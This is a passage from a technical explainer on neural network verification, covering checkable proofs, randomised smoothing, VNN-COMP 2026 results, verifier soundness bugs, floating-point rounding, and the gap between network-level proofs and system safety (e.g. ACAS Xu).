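which has the same value for every allowed input. The new network has three undecided units instead of one, so a verifier that simply lists combinations faces eight instead of two. A tool called Relusplitter uses this idea to turn existing benchmarks into harder ones without changing what the networks compute.

### Proofs that another program can check

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce proof trees like the one above. To keep the trees small, it records lemmas, which are tighter bounds that follow from the shape of a ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5. A weighted sum of linear constraints cannot express this step, so each lemma includes a certificate for the bound it starts from and the name of the rule that gives the new bound.

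Marabou records lemmas before it can determine whether the proof will need them. In the small network, it might record that the first unit is always active and that r₁ therefore equals x + 1. Neither certificate above uses this lemma, because r₁ ≥ x + 1 and r₁ ≥ 0 are enough, so it can be removed.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* automates this clean-up. It works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas that the leaf's certificate uses, directly or through other lemmas. It then looks for certificates whose sums are further below zero than necessary. For example, if the radius is 0.8, the lemma is r₁ ≥ 0.2 and the sum for the inactive case is −0.6. The weaker bound r₁ ≥ 0 gives −0.5, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma is unnecessary.

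The table shows average results for four benchmarks, with each lemma or leaf counted as one step. The Cersyve networks help certify control systems, and the CORA networks classify handwritten digits.

| Benchmark | Steps before | Steps after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Cersyve | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| CORA | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
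| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

For CORA, checking a full proof took longer than the 1,278 seconds Marabou needed to find it. Minimising the proof added about 305 seconds to Marabou's running time but cut checking time by 1,367 seconds.

These averages cover only queries that every version of the program solved, so they exclude proofs that were too large to finish. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries and proved 82 properties. A version whose only change was to remove unused lemmas never ran out of memory and proved 107.

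A checker written by the verifier's developers may share their mistakes. Isac and colleagues therefore made their Marabou-based verifier, PICID, write proofs in a standard format called Alethe. An independent program, Carcara, can check these proofs without rounding errors. The single-threaded version of PICID proved 95 ACAS Xu properties, and Carcara fully accepted 94 of the proofs. The remaining proof contained a step that PICID had marked as unproven. Checking took 503 seconds on average, not much less than the 631 seconds for verification.

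Isac and colleagues compared PICID with NeuralSAT, a faster verifier that produces less detailed proofs. NeuralSAT returned UNSAT for 135 ACAS Xu queries, taking 76 seconds on average, but only 58 of its proofs passed its own checker. Another 22 checks ran out of time or memory, and the other 55 queries produced no proof. NeuralSAT settled more queries than PICID but gave fewer answers that someone else could confirm.

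PICID's proofs also do not cover the simplification that Marabou applies to each query before the search begins. Carcara has no formal proof of its own correctness. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for such proofs, and it works only for small networks because it does not support basic optimisations. The largest networks in their own tests had 1,024 hidden units.

Abstraction could make proofs for larger networks manageable. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that a simplified network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the original must then satisfy it too.

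Suppose a larger network's margin equals the repaired network's margin minus 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.8). For x up to 1, the extra unit outputs at most 0.2, so it lowers the margin by at most 0.04. The simplified network replaces this unit with a reduction in the output's bias of anywhere from 0 to 0.04. The proof tree for the repaired network showed that its margin is at least 0.05, so the simplified network's margin is at least 0.01. The larger network's margin is also at least 0.01, because it always lies within the simplified network's range.

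Elboher and colleagues expect such proofs to be much smaller, but they had not yet implemented the method or measured any proofs.

### Evidence from random tests

When a proof is infeasible, random tests can still put an upper bound on how common failures are. Suppose a share p of the allowed inputs fail and a developer tests n inputs drawn at random. The network passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5 percent once p is more than about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.3 percent of the allowed inputs fail.

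This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests, but an attacker needs only one failing input and does not choose inputs at random. The digit image in the first section had more than 10^1,100 permitted variations. A billion successful tests would limit the failing share to about three in a billion, which could still leave more than 10^1,091 failing images.

Some competition entrants use evidence of this kind. SobolBox samples inputs, uses optimisation to push the network's outputs as high and as low as it can, and answers UNSAT if these extremes do not violate the property. For the repaired network, the lowest margin it could find would be 0.05 or more, while a verifier's lower bound is always 0.05 or less, so only the verifier's bound rules out anything lower. SobolBox's developer calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound", and the organisers marked two of its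 answers as wrong. NNV and n2v include another statistical method, conformal prediction, which NNV's developers say works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but its guarantee covers inputs that an attacker chooses. It builds a smoothed classifier, which makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them and returns the most common answer.

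Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far its answer can be trusted. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network answers A with probability p, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then answers A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p, so for p = 0.977 it is about 2. The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the probability of A cannot change by much.

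The original small network, with a weight of 4, answers A for every input below 6/7. At x = 0 and σ = 0.5, the noisy copies fall in that range with probability p = 0.957. The certified distance is 6/7, exactly the distance at which the smoothed classifier changes its answer. In practice, the developer must estimate p from samples. If the network answers A for 957 of 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.945 with 95 percent confidence, and the certified distance falls to about 0.80.

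The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The network itself outputs B at the hidden spike at −0.25, but so few noisy copies land on the spike that p falls only to about 0.949. The certified distance is then 0.82, which covers −0.25, and the smoothed classifier does output A there. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction. Sampling also gives both the certificate and the predictions a small chance of error.

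Smoothing works for networks of any size or design because it only needs to run them. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a photograph, moves each value by about a third of a brightness level.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The 2026 competition shows broadly what exact and bound-based methods can do. Thirteen tools took part. Each received networks in ONNX, a standard file format, and properties in VNN-LIB, and ran on one of several cloud computers of equal cost. The people who proposed each benchmark also set its time limits, which were supposed to total at most six hours, though two benchmarks had totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The regular track had 3,373 queries from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted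 for.

α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs in this track, which together cover 94 percent of the queries. The figure is 91 percent without safeNLP, whose tiny networks account for nearly a third of the queries. Of the remaining 209 queries, 208 ended without an answer and one received an answer that the organisers marked as wrong.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

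| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

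VGG-16 was the largest network in the track, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The lattice networks have just two inputs. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and their properties allow every pixel to change.

For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images on which PGD found a failure and images for which simple linear bounds gave a proof. This deliberately left hard queries, so the share that a verifier solves is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary images.

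ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported all 200 properties on this benchmark as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the proposers had used 1,000 restarts of PGD to filter the images, so the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that ACT's results are correct. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. A checkable proof for each answer would settle this, and the organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

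## When the verifier's answer is wrong for the network that runs

A bug in a verifier can make it report a false property as proved. Even without bugs, a verifier's answer may not apply to the network in use, because most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round most results.

### Bugs in verifiers

ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs for vision transformers in 2026 have a precedent. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou also reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

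Zhou and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of false properties for which they already knew a counterexample. It contains 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples to local robustness. Because many verifiers try an attack first, a planted counterexample tests the proof code only if attacks miss it. They kept only those that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each could find. They also included 260 queries without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

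The table shows how many of the 206 false properties each verifier "proved" within 100 seconds per query. Two of the verifiers can split a query either by the state of hidden units or by dividing the input region.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on hidden units | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 | average pooling |
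| NeuralSAT, splitting on hidden units | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 10 tanh, 19 vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The two verifiers that produced no false proofs could not process the vision transformers, where the older Marabou made most of its errors. All the verifiers also left most of the planted queries unsettled, so zero false proofs in the table is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound.

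α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Until then, someone who checked α,β-CROWN's answer with NeuralSAT could have received the same false proof twice and taken it for independent confirmation.

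The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with part of the commercial solver Gurobi.

### Benchmarks with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark provides another way to know the right answer. Edoardo Manino generated its logic puzzles knowing which ones had a solution. A verifier that returns UNSAT for a solvable puzzle has produced a false proof, and one that returns SAT for an unsolvable puzzle has reported a violation that does not exist. Ladner and colleagues list 14 incorrect results on this benchmark for SuperSimple and one for CORA. They plan to explore using such known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

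Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generated queries for which the property is certain to hold, so any reported violation must be wrong. They evaluated five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular tools.

The competition also includes a version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in that year's version was false. A developer who knew this could have avoided penalties by never answering UNSAT. The 2026 version has 60 queries, and several tools proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track was on this benchmark, which its team had proposed. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results on it.

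A verifier can also check its own bounds while it runs. ACT's developers report that their tool runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values fall within the computed bounds. For the repaired small network, a verifier might compute that the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere. Running the network at x = 1 gives a margin of 0.05, so the bound must be wrong. This check only catches errors that show up at the sampled inputs.

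### Proving that a verifier is correct

A proof checker can confirm individual answers, but some researchers have proved the verification program itself correct. This is easiest for a simple method, such as one based on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how quickly the margin can change. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their margins differ by at most L·d. The network is therefore robust at x for radius ε if

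h(x) > L·ε.

For the original small network, the steepest slope of the margin is 3.5, so L = 3.5 is the smallest valid constant. In large networks the smallest constant is hard to find, so certifiers multiply the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Here those factors are √2 for the hidden layer and about 4.03 for the output, so L is about 5.7. Since h(0) = 1, the certifier can prove robustness at 0 for any radius below about 0.175. The true limit is 6/7, or about 0.857.

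*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) applies this idea in two stages. The certifier computes upper bounds on the network's Lipschitz constants once, then uses them to check each output. The researchers verified both stages in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier.

Doing this for a full verifier is harder because it has far more code. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk, also in Dafny. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses the rules by which certifiers compute bounds. The proof has to cover networks of any size and shape, because a certifier may take different steps on different architectures.

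### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant binary digits. Double precision has 53 and single precision has 24. Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore has to be rounded, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. As a result, the order of a calculation matters. Working from left to right,

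2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both answers would be 1. Single precision has the same problem from 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of terms. Szász and colleagues note that the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, this order can change from one run to the next.

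Rounding matters most where the margin is close to zero. At x = 6/7, the original small network's margin is exactly zero, which counts as a failure, but a binary computer cannot store 6/7 exactly. The nearest double-precision number is slightly too small, and the nearest single-precision number is slightly too large. The table shows the margin a program computes from each stored value.

| Calculation at x = 6/7 | Computed margin | Result |
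|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0 | fails |
| Double precision, as the network is written | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | passes |
| Double precision, simplified to 3 − 3.5x | 0 | fails |
| Single precision, as the network is written | 0 | fails |

If a verifier returns x = 6/7 and the developer replays it in double precision, the counterexample disappears. Unlike a spurious counterexample caused by approximation, this one is real for the network that the verifier analysed. A developer can often avoid the problem by asking for the input with the lowest margin. At x = 1 the margin is −0.5, which is too far below zero for rounding to hide the counterexample.

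The opposite error is more dangerous because a proved property can fail in use. Suppose that repair had lowered the small network's weight w from 4 only to 2.99999999. The lowest margin on the interval from −1 to 1 would then be 0.000000005, so a verifier could correctly prove the property. If the developer then stores the weights in single precision, w rounds to exactly 3 and the margin at x = 1 becomes zero. With w = 2.9, the lowest margin is 0.05, and rounding to single precision does no harm.

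Rounding can also break other kinds of properties. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that it can in single precision. At x = 16,777,216, adding 1 has no effect, so the result is 1. At x = 16,777,218, the sum rounds up to 16,777,220, and the result falls to about 0.9999999. The paper studies tools that verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations, but notes that earlier attempts to use such tools on neural networks had mixed results.

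### How often rounding defeats a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that false proofs of this kind occur in real image classifiers. They used the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. For each network, they took 32 images that the verifier had proved robust and adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched for adversarial examples in five implementations of each network, for 320 cases in total.

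| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

There were adversarial examples in 82 cases, all within the radius that the verifier had declared safe. The Winograd method, which is faster but less precise, accounted for 32 of them. These results cover only images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary proof is wrong. But they show that the same proof can hold for one implementation of a network and fail for another.

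Szász and colleagues conclude more generally that a verifier that is sound for a network's real-valued model is not necessarily sound for the deployed network. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results.

The standard file formats do not define which calculation is correct. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the network format ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image classifiers, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so each tool read it slightly differently. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing rules.

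### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes competitions between verifiers hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged false. For example, the original small network is robust for a radius of 0.8571 but fails at x = 0.8572, just outside it. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for refuting it.

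Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter procedure that they introduced in 2026:

1. The input must lie inside the allowed region exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers ignore any output values that the tool supplies and run the network themselves, on a processor with fixed software versions.
3. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It also shows that any tool which claimed a proof was wrong.
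4. If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool receives full points, but the result cannot be used against a tool that claimed a proof.

Suppose the small network has w = 2.9999 and therefore a margin of 0.00005 at x = 1. The property is true, but a tool's report of x = 1 as a violation falls into the separate class. That tool and one that proves the property both receive full points, so contradictory answers can still score, but a borderline input can no longer overturn a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed version of the software makes the decision repeatable, but that it still depends on the implementation.

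The table shows the incorrect results in the main track of the 2026 competition. The counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
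| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The organisers accepted none of its reported violations, so its total score is a poor measure of the quality of its reasoning. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the safeNLP text classifiers. It answered 963 of that benchmark's 1,080 queries correctly, but the penalties outweighed the points and it scored zero there.

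The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, had no incorrect results. This is encouraging for Vibecheck, the tool built with a coding agent, which gave 3,108 correct answers. But these tools may still have produced false proofs that no other tool refuted.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

A certifier can protect against rounding by requiring a larger margin, provided that it can prove how large the rounding errors might be. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for the Lipschitz method. In simplified form, the new condition is

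h(x) > L·ε + D,

where D is an upper limit on how much rounding can affect the comparison between x and any other input within the radius. D has to be a separate term because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so no Lipschitz constant can account for it. For the small network at x = 0, a D of one millionth would shorten the certified radius of 0.175 by only about 0.0000002.

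Murray tested whether the extra term is necessary by searching for false certificates from the Dafny-verified certifier, and found 30 for each of three image classifiers. Their radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The certifier issued them even though it makes no rounding errors of its own and its Lipschitz constants usually overstate how quickly the margin can fall, which might have left enough slack to absorb the network's rounding.

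At the radii commonly used for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images. After someone tampered with the weights, the certifier issued false certificates for at least 0.25 to 7.9 percent of the test images it certified, depending on the network, although the networks' accuracy had hardly changed. Real-number certificates may therefore be adequate in practice for networks that developers train themselves, but they are less trustworthy for networks from unknown sources.

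Murray's certifier rejected every certificate for which the search had found a counterexample. It takes milliseconds per input, and on most of the networks it proved almost as many test inputs robust as the real-number version did. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network's rounding errors more precisely before deployment closed most of it. With its standard settings, ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding, proved almost nothing on four of five image classifiers in single precision.

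The new method measures changes only by their Euclidean length, and its theory excludes activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, whose floating-point versions introduce further rounding. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, which checks every step of a mathematical proof, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program without such a proof. Murray developed both the proof and the certifier with AI tools, then reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorems, because Rocq can confirm that a proof is valid but not that its definitions describe the intended network.

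### Whole numbers and fixed orders

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating point altogether by using quantised networks, which store and compute with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total becomes too large to store. For the repaired small network, let n be the input in hundredths, so that n runs from −100 to 100. The margin in thousandths is then

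500 + 5·ReLU(n + 100) − 29·ReLU(n − 50).

At n = 100 this gives 500 + 1,000 − 1,450 = 50, which is exactly 0.05. Every correct implementation will agree.

The developer has to verify the quantised network itself, because quantisation changes the weights. Rounding w = 2.99999999 to the nearest hundredth gives 3, and the property fails just as it did in single precision. Deep quantised networks usually also round values between layers, and the verifier has to account for each rounding step.

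If the network has to use floating point, the developer can specify exactly how it does the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds for the deployed network if it performs the additions in the same order as the network, with the same precision and rounding rules. The proof covers only that setup, so a new graphics card or an updated software library could invalidate it. Fixing the order may also slow the network on parallel hardware.

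When the order of operations can vary, the verifier has to allow for every order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard even for a single sum. In 2025, they knew of no verifier that was sound under these conditions.

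## What a proved property leaves out

If a verifier has proved a property, an independent checker has accepted the proof, and rounding does not affect the result, then the network gives an acceptable output for every input the property covers. It may still fail on other inputs, and the system around it may fail even when the network does not.

### Proofs around single images

α,β-CROWN reached a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, which means it proved 6,604 separate properties, each covering small changes to one image. None of these proofs covers a new image. If new images come from the same source as the test images, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the verifier could certify between about 65 and 67 percent of them. This is a statistical estimate, which may no longer hold if the camera or weather changes.

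The developer could also run the verifier on each new photograph as it arrives. This can prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere within the radius, but not that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the photograph yet.

The proofs also cover only inputs within the radius. For the repaired small network, the proof covers inputs from −1 to 1, and the network's answer changes to B at about 1.02. If the correct answer at 1.05 is still A, the network is wrong at an input the proof doesn't cover.

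Some changes that people hardly notice are large when measured pixel by pixel. Moving a white digit one pixel to the right turns some black pixels white, which is ten times the change that ε = 0.1 allows. Covering movements or rotations requires a separate property.

The competition's MetaRoom benchmark does this for a camera in a room. According to Ladner and colleagues, it limits each pixel to the range of values that pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier must check every image within those limits. The movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres along one axis or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce slanted handwritten digits. The verifier analyses this network together with the classifier, so a proof covers only the slants that the network can produce.

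### Global properties

A global property applies to all inputs instead of the surroundings of chosen ones. The obvious global version of robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class:

for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

No useful classifier satisfies this. If a network's scores change continuously and it uses more than one class, there must be a boundary between classes, and inputs just on either side of it are classified differently. For example, the repaired small network classifies 1.02 as A and 1.03 as B.

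Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more realistic version, confidence-based robustness, which exempts inputs close to such a boundary. The repaired network's margin changes by at most 2.4 for each unit of x, so wherever one class leads by more than 0.24, the answer stays the same for all inputs within 0.1. The property holds on the entire number line and exempts only the inputs between about 0.92 and 1.12. It does not show that any answer is correct, because a network with the two classes swapped would have the same property.

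Global properties are also harder to prove. The query has to compare two inputs, so it contains two copies of the network. Because the inputs can lie anywhere, many more units are undecided, meaning they can be either active or inactive. In the repaired network, one of the two units is undecided on the interval from −1 to 1, but both are undecided over the whole number line, so the two copies have four undecided units. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express such a comparison directly, but version 2.0 can describe several networks in one query.

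It is also hard to decide which inputs a property should cover. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require anything of a network on inputs it will never receive. Ideally, a property would cover all realistic inputs and no others, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of "realistic". Developers therefore use small regions around known examples, so the property is again local robustness.

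The problem is easier when each input is a physical quantity with a known range. For example, the competition's Cersyve benchmark contains control systems with two to six variables, and their safety properties must hold for every state within fixed bounds.

### From sentences to boxes

A verifier works with numbers, so somebody has to translate the objects a property describes into a region of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the resulting mismatch between the objects and the region. Even a yes-or-no input can cause it. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", listing the two values separately for many such inputs makes verification very slow. Developers usually allow everything from 0 to 1 instead, and the verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which stands for neither "yes" nor "no".

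The gap is much wider for language. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can, for example, ask whether a chatbot is a machine in an almost unlimited number of ways. The classifier in the safeNLP benchmark should recognise them all, but each box in the benchmark encloses the embeddings (lists of numbers meant to capture meaning) of only a sample.

Such a box is a poor match for the meaning of the question in several ways:

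- Most of its points match no sentence. A box with 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, while the sample behind it contains only a limited number of wordings.
- It can miss wordings that nobody sampled. Their embeddings may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.
- It can contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues started from a user who likes talking to humans and asks, "are you one?" A language model reworded this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If that sentence lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

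Nobody can inspect the box to find such errors, because no general method turns an embedding back into a sentence. This also makes the competition results hard to interpret. Each of the 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The share of proved boxes therefore does not measure the share of questions a chatbot would recognise.

Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off in regions of fixed size drawn around single sentences. Boxes built from reworded sentences were easier to verify and also contained more unseen sentences, partly because their size was more suitable and partly because their shape fitted the meaning more closely. Rotating a box can improve the fit further.

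The proof also leaves out the model that computes the embeddings. In safeNLP this is Sentence-BERT, a language model far larger than the classifier. If a developer replaces or updates it, the same sentences may get different embeddings that the old proofs don't cover.

### From a network to a system

Users care about what a whole program does. Cordeiro and colleagues set out what a proof about a program would need. Let f be the network, e the step that turns real objects into numbers, and u the step that turns the network's output back into something meaningful. Together these form a component, which a larger program uses. The argument has three parts:

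1. The network f has a certain property.
2. Whenever a network has this property, the component built from it with e and u has the property the program relies on.
3. Whenever a component has that property, the program does what its users need.

Suppose the repaired small network controls a pump, where A means "keep running" and B means "shut down". The component converts a temperature T in degrees Celsius into x = (T − 100)/50. Users need the pump to keep running during normal operation.

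The proof by hand established the first part, that the network answers A for every x from −1 to 1. The second part follows from the formula, because temperatures from 50 to 150 degrees give exactly this range. But if someone installs a sensor that reports Fahrenheit, 150 degrees Celsius arrives as 302, x becomes 4.04 and the network shuts the pump down, even though the proof about the network is still correct. Only someone who knows the plant can establish the third part, which requires that normal operation stays between 50 and 150 degrees and that nothing else in the program stops the pump.

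Aircraft manufacturers already combine proofs in this way for ordinary software. Urban and Miné describe how the tool Frama-C proves properties of individual functions, assuming the program has no invalid memory accesses or arithmetic overflows. Another tool, Astrée, checks that assumption for the whole program. A verified compiler, CompCert, then ensures that the compiled code behaves like the source code. Support for neural networks is much less developed. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues knew of only one language, Vehicle, that lets developers state a property in terms of the original problem and translates it into a query for a verifier.

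### A collision made of separate decisions

The ACAS Xu networks show how much a property of a network can differ from a property of the system that uses it. Each standard property concerns one piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the network advises again a second later.

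They made the task as easy for the system as they could. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every piece of advice at once, and both aircraft kept a constant speed, with the intruder flying straight. Their method works backwards from a collision:

1. Divide all possible near collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into small groups.
2. For each group and each possible turn, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
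3. Round these earlier positions, headings and speeds to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep only those where the advice really would have been that turn.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search always runs out of earlier states, a system that rounds its inputs in this way is safe. If the search reaches the starting distance, it has found a possible path to a collision, which the researchers then replayed with the original networks, without rounding.

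The first attempt divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, a fast intruder approached from behind. The aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system told it to turn, which steered it back into the intruder's way. In another, the collision came soon after the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch happened as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −π to π. The direction barely changed, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

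The standard properties could not exclude these failures, because they do not describe how one decision leads to the next. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and combined speeds of at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, a near collision will happen even when the network satisfies Property 3.

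Simulation was not a good substitute either. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, batches averaged about 17 near collisions. When the vertical distance was changing, there was only about one near collision in every 14 batches. All of these involved an aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less, while the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

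The search also proved that the version that rounds its inputs is safe under the same assumptions when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. To use the result, a developer would have to build the rounding into the system. Because the proof assumes perfect sensors, the system may still not be safe with real ones. A failure found under the same assumption, however, is a fault in the system itself. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes the more general point that formal guarantees are only as good as the model of the world behind them.

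### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Their central operation, attention, updates each token using a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network computes these weights by multiplying numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from another. Both sets of numbers can change with the input, whereas every weight in the small network is fixed.

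This makes bounds harder to compute. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k. Both are valid linear bounds, but either can be very loose. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of two such bounds and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds for ReLU. This method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could.

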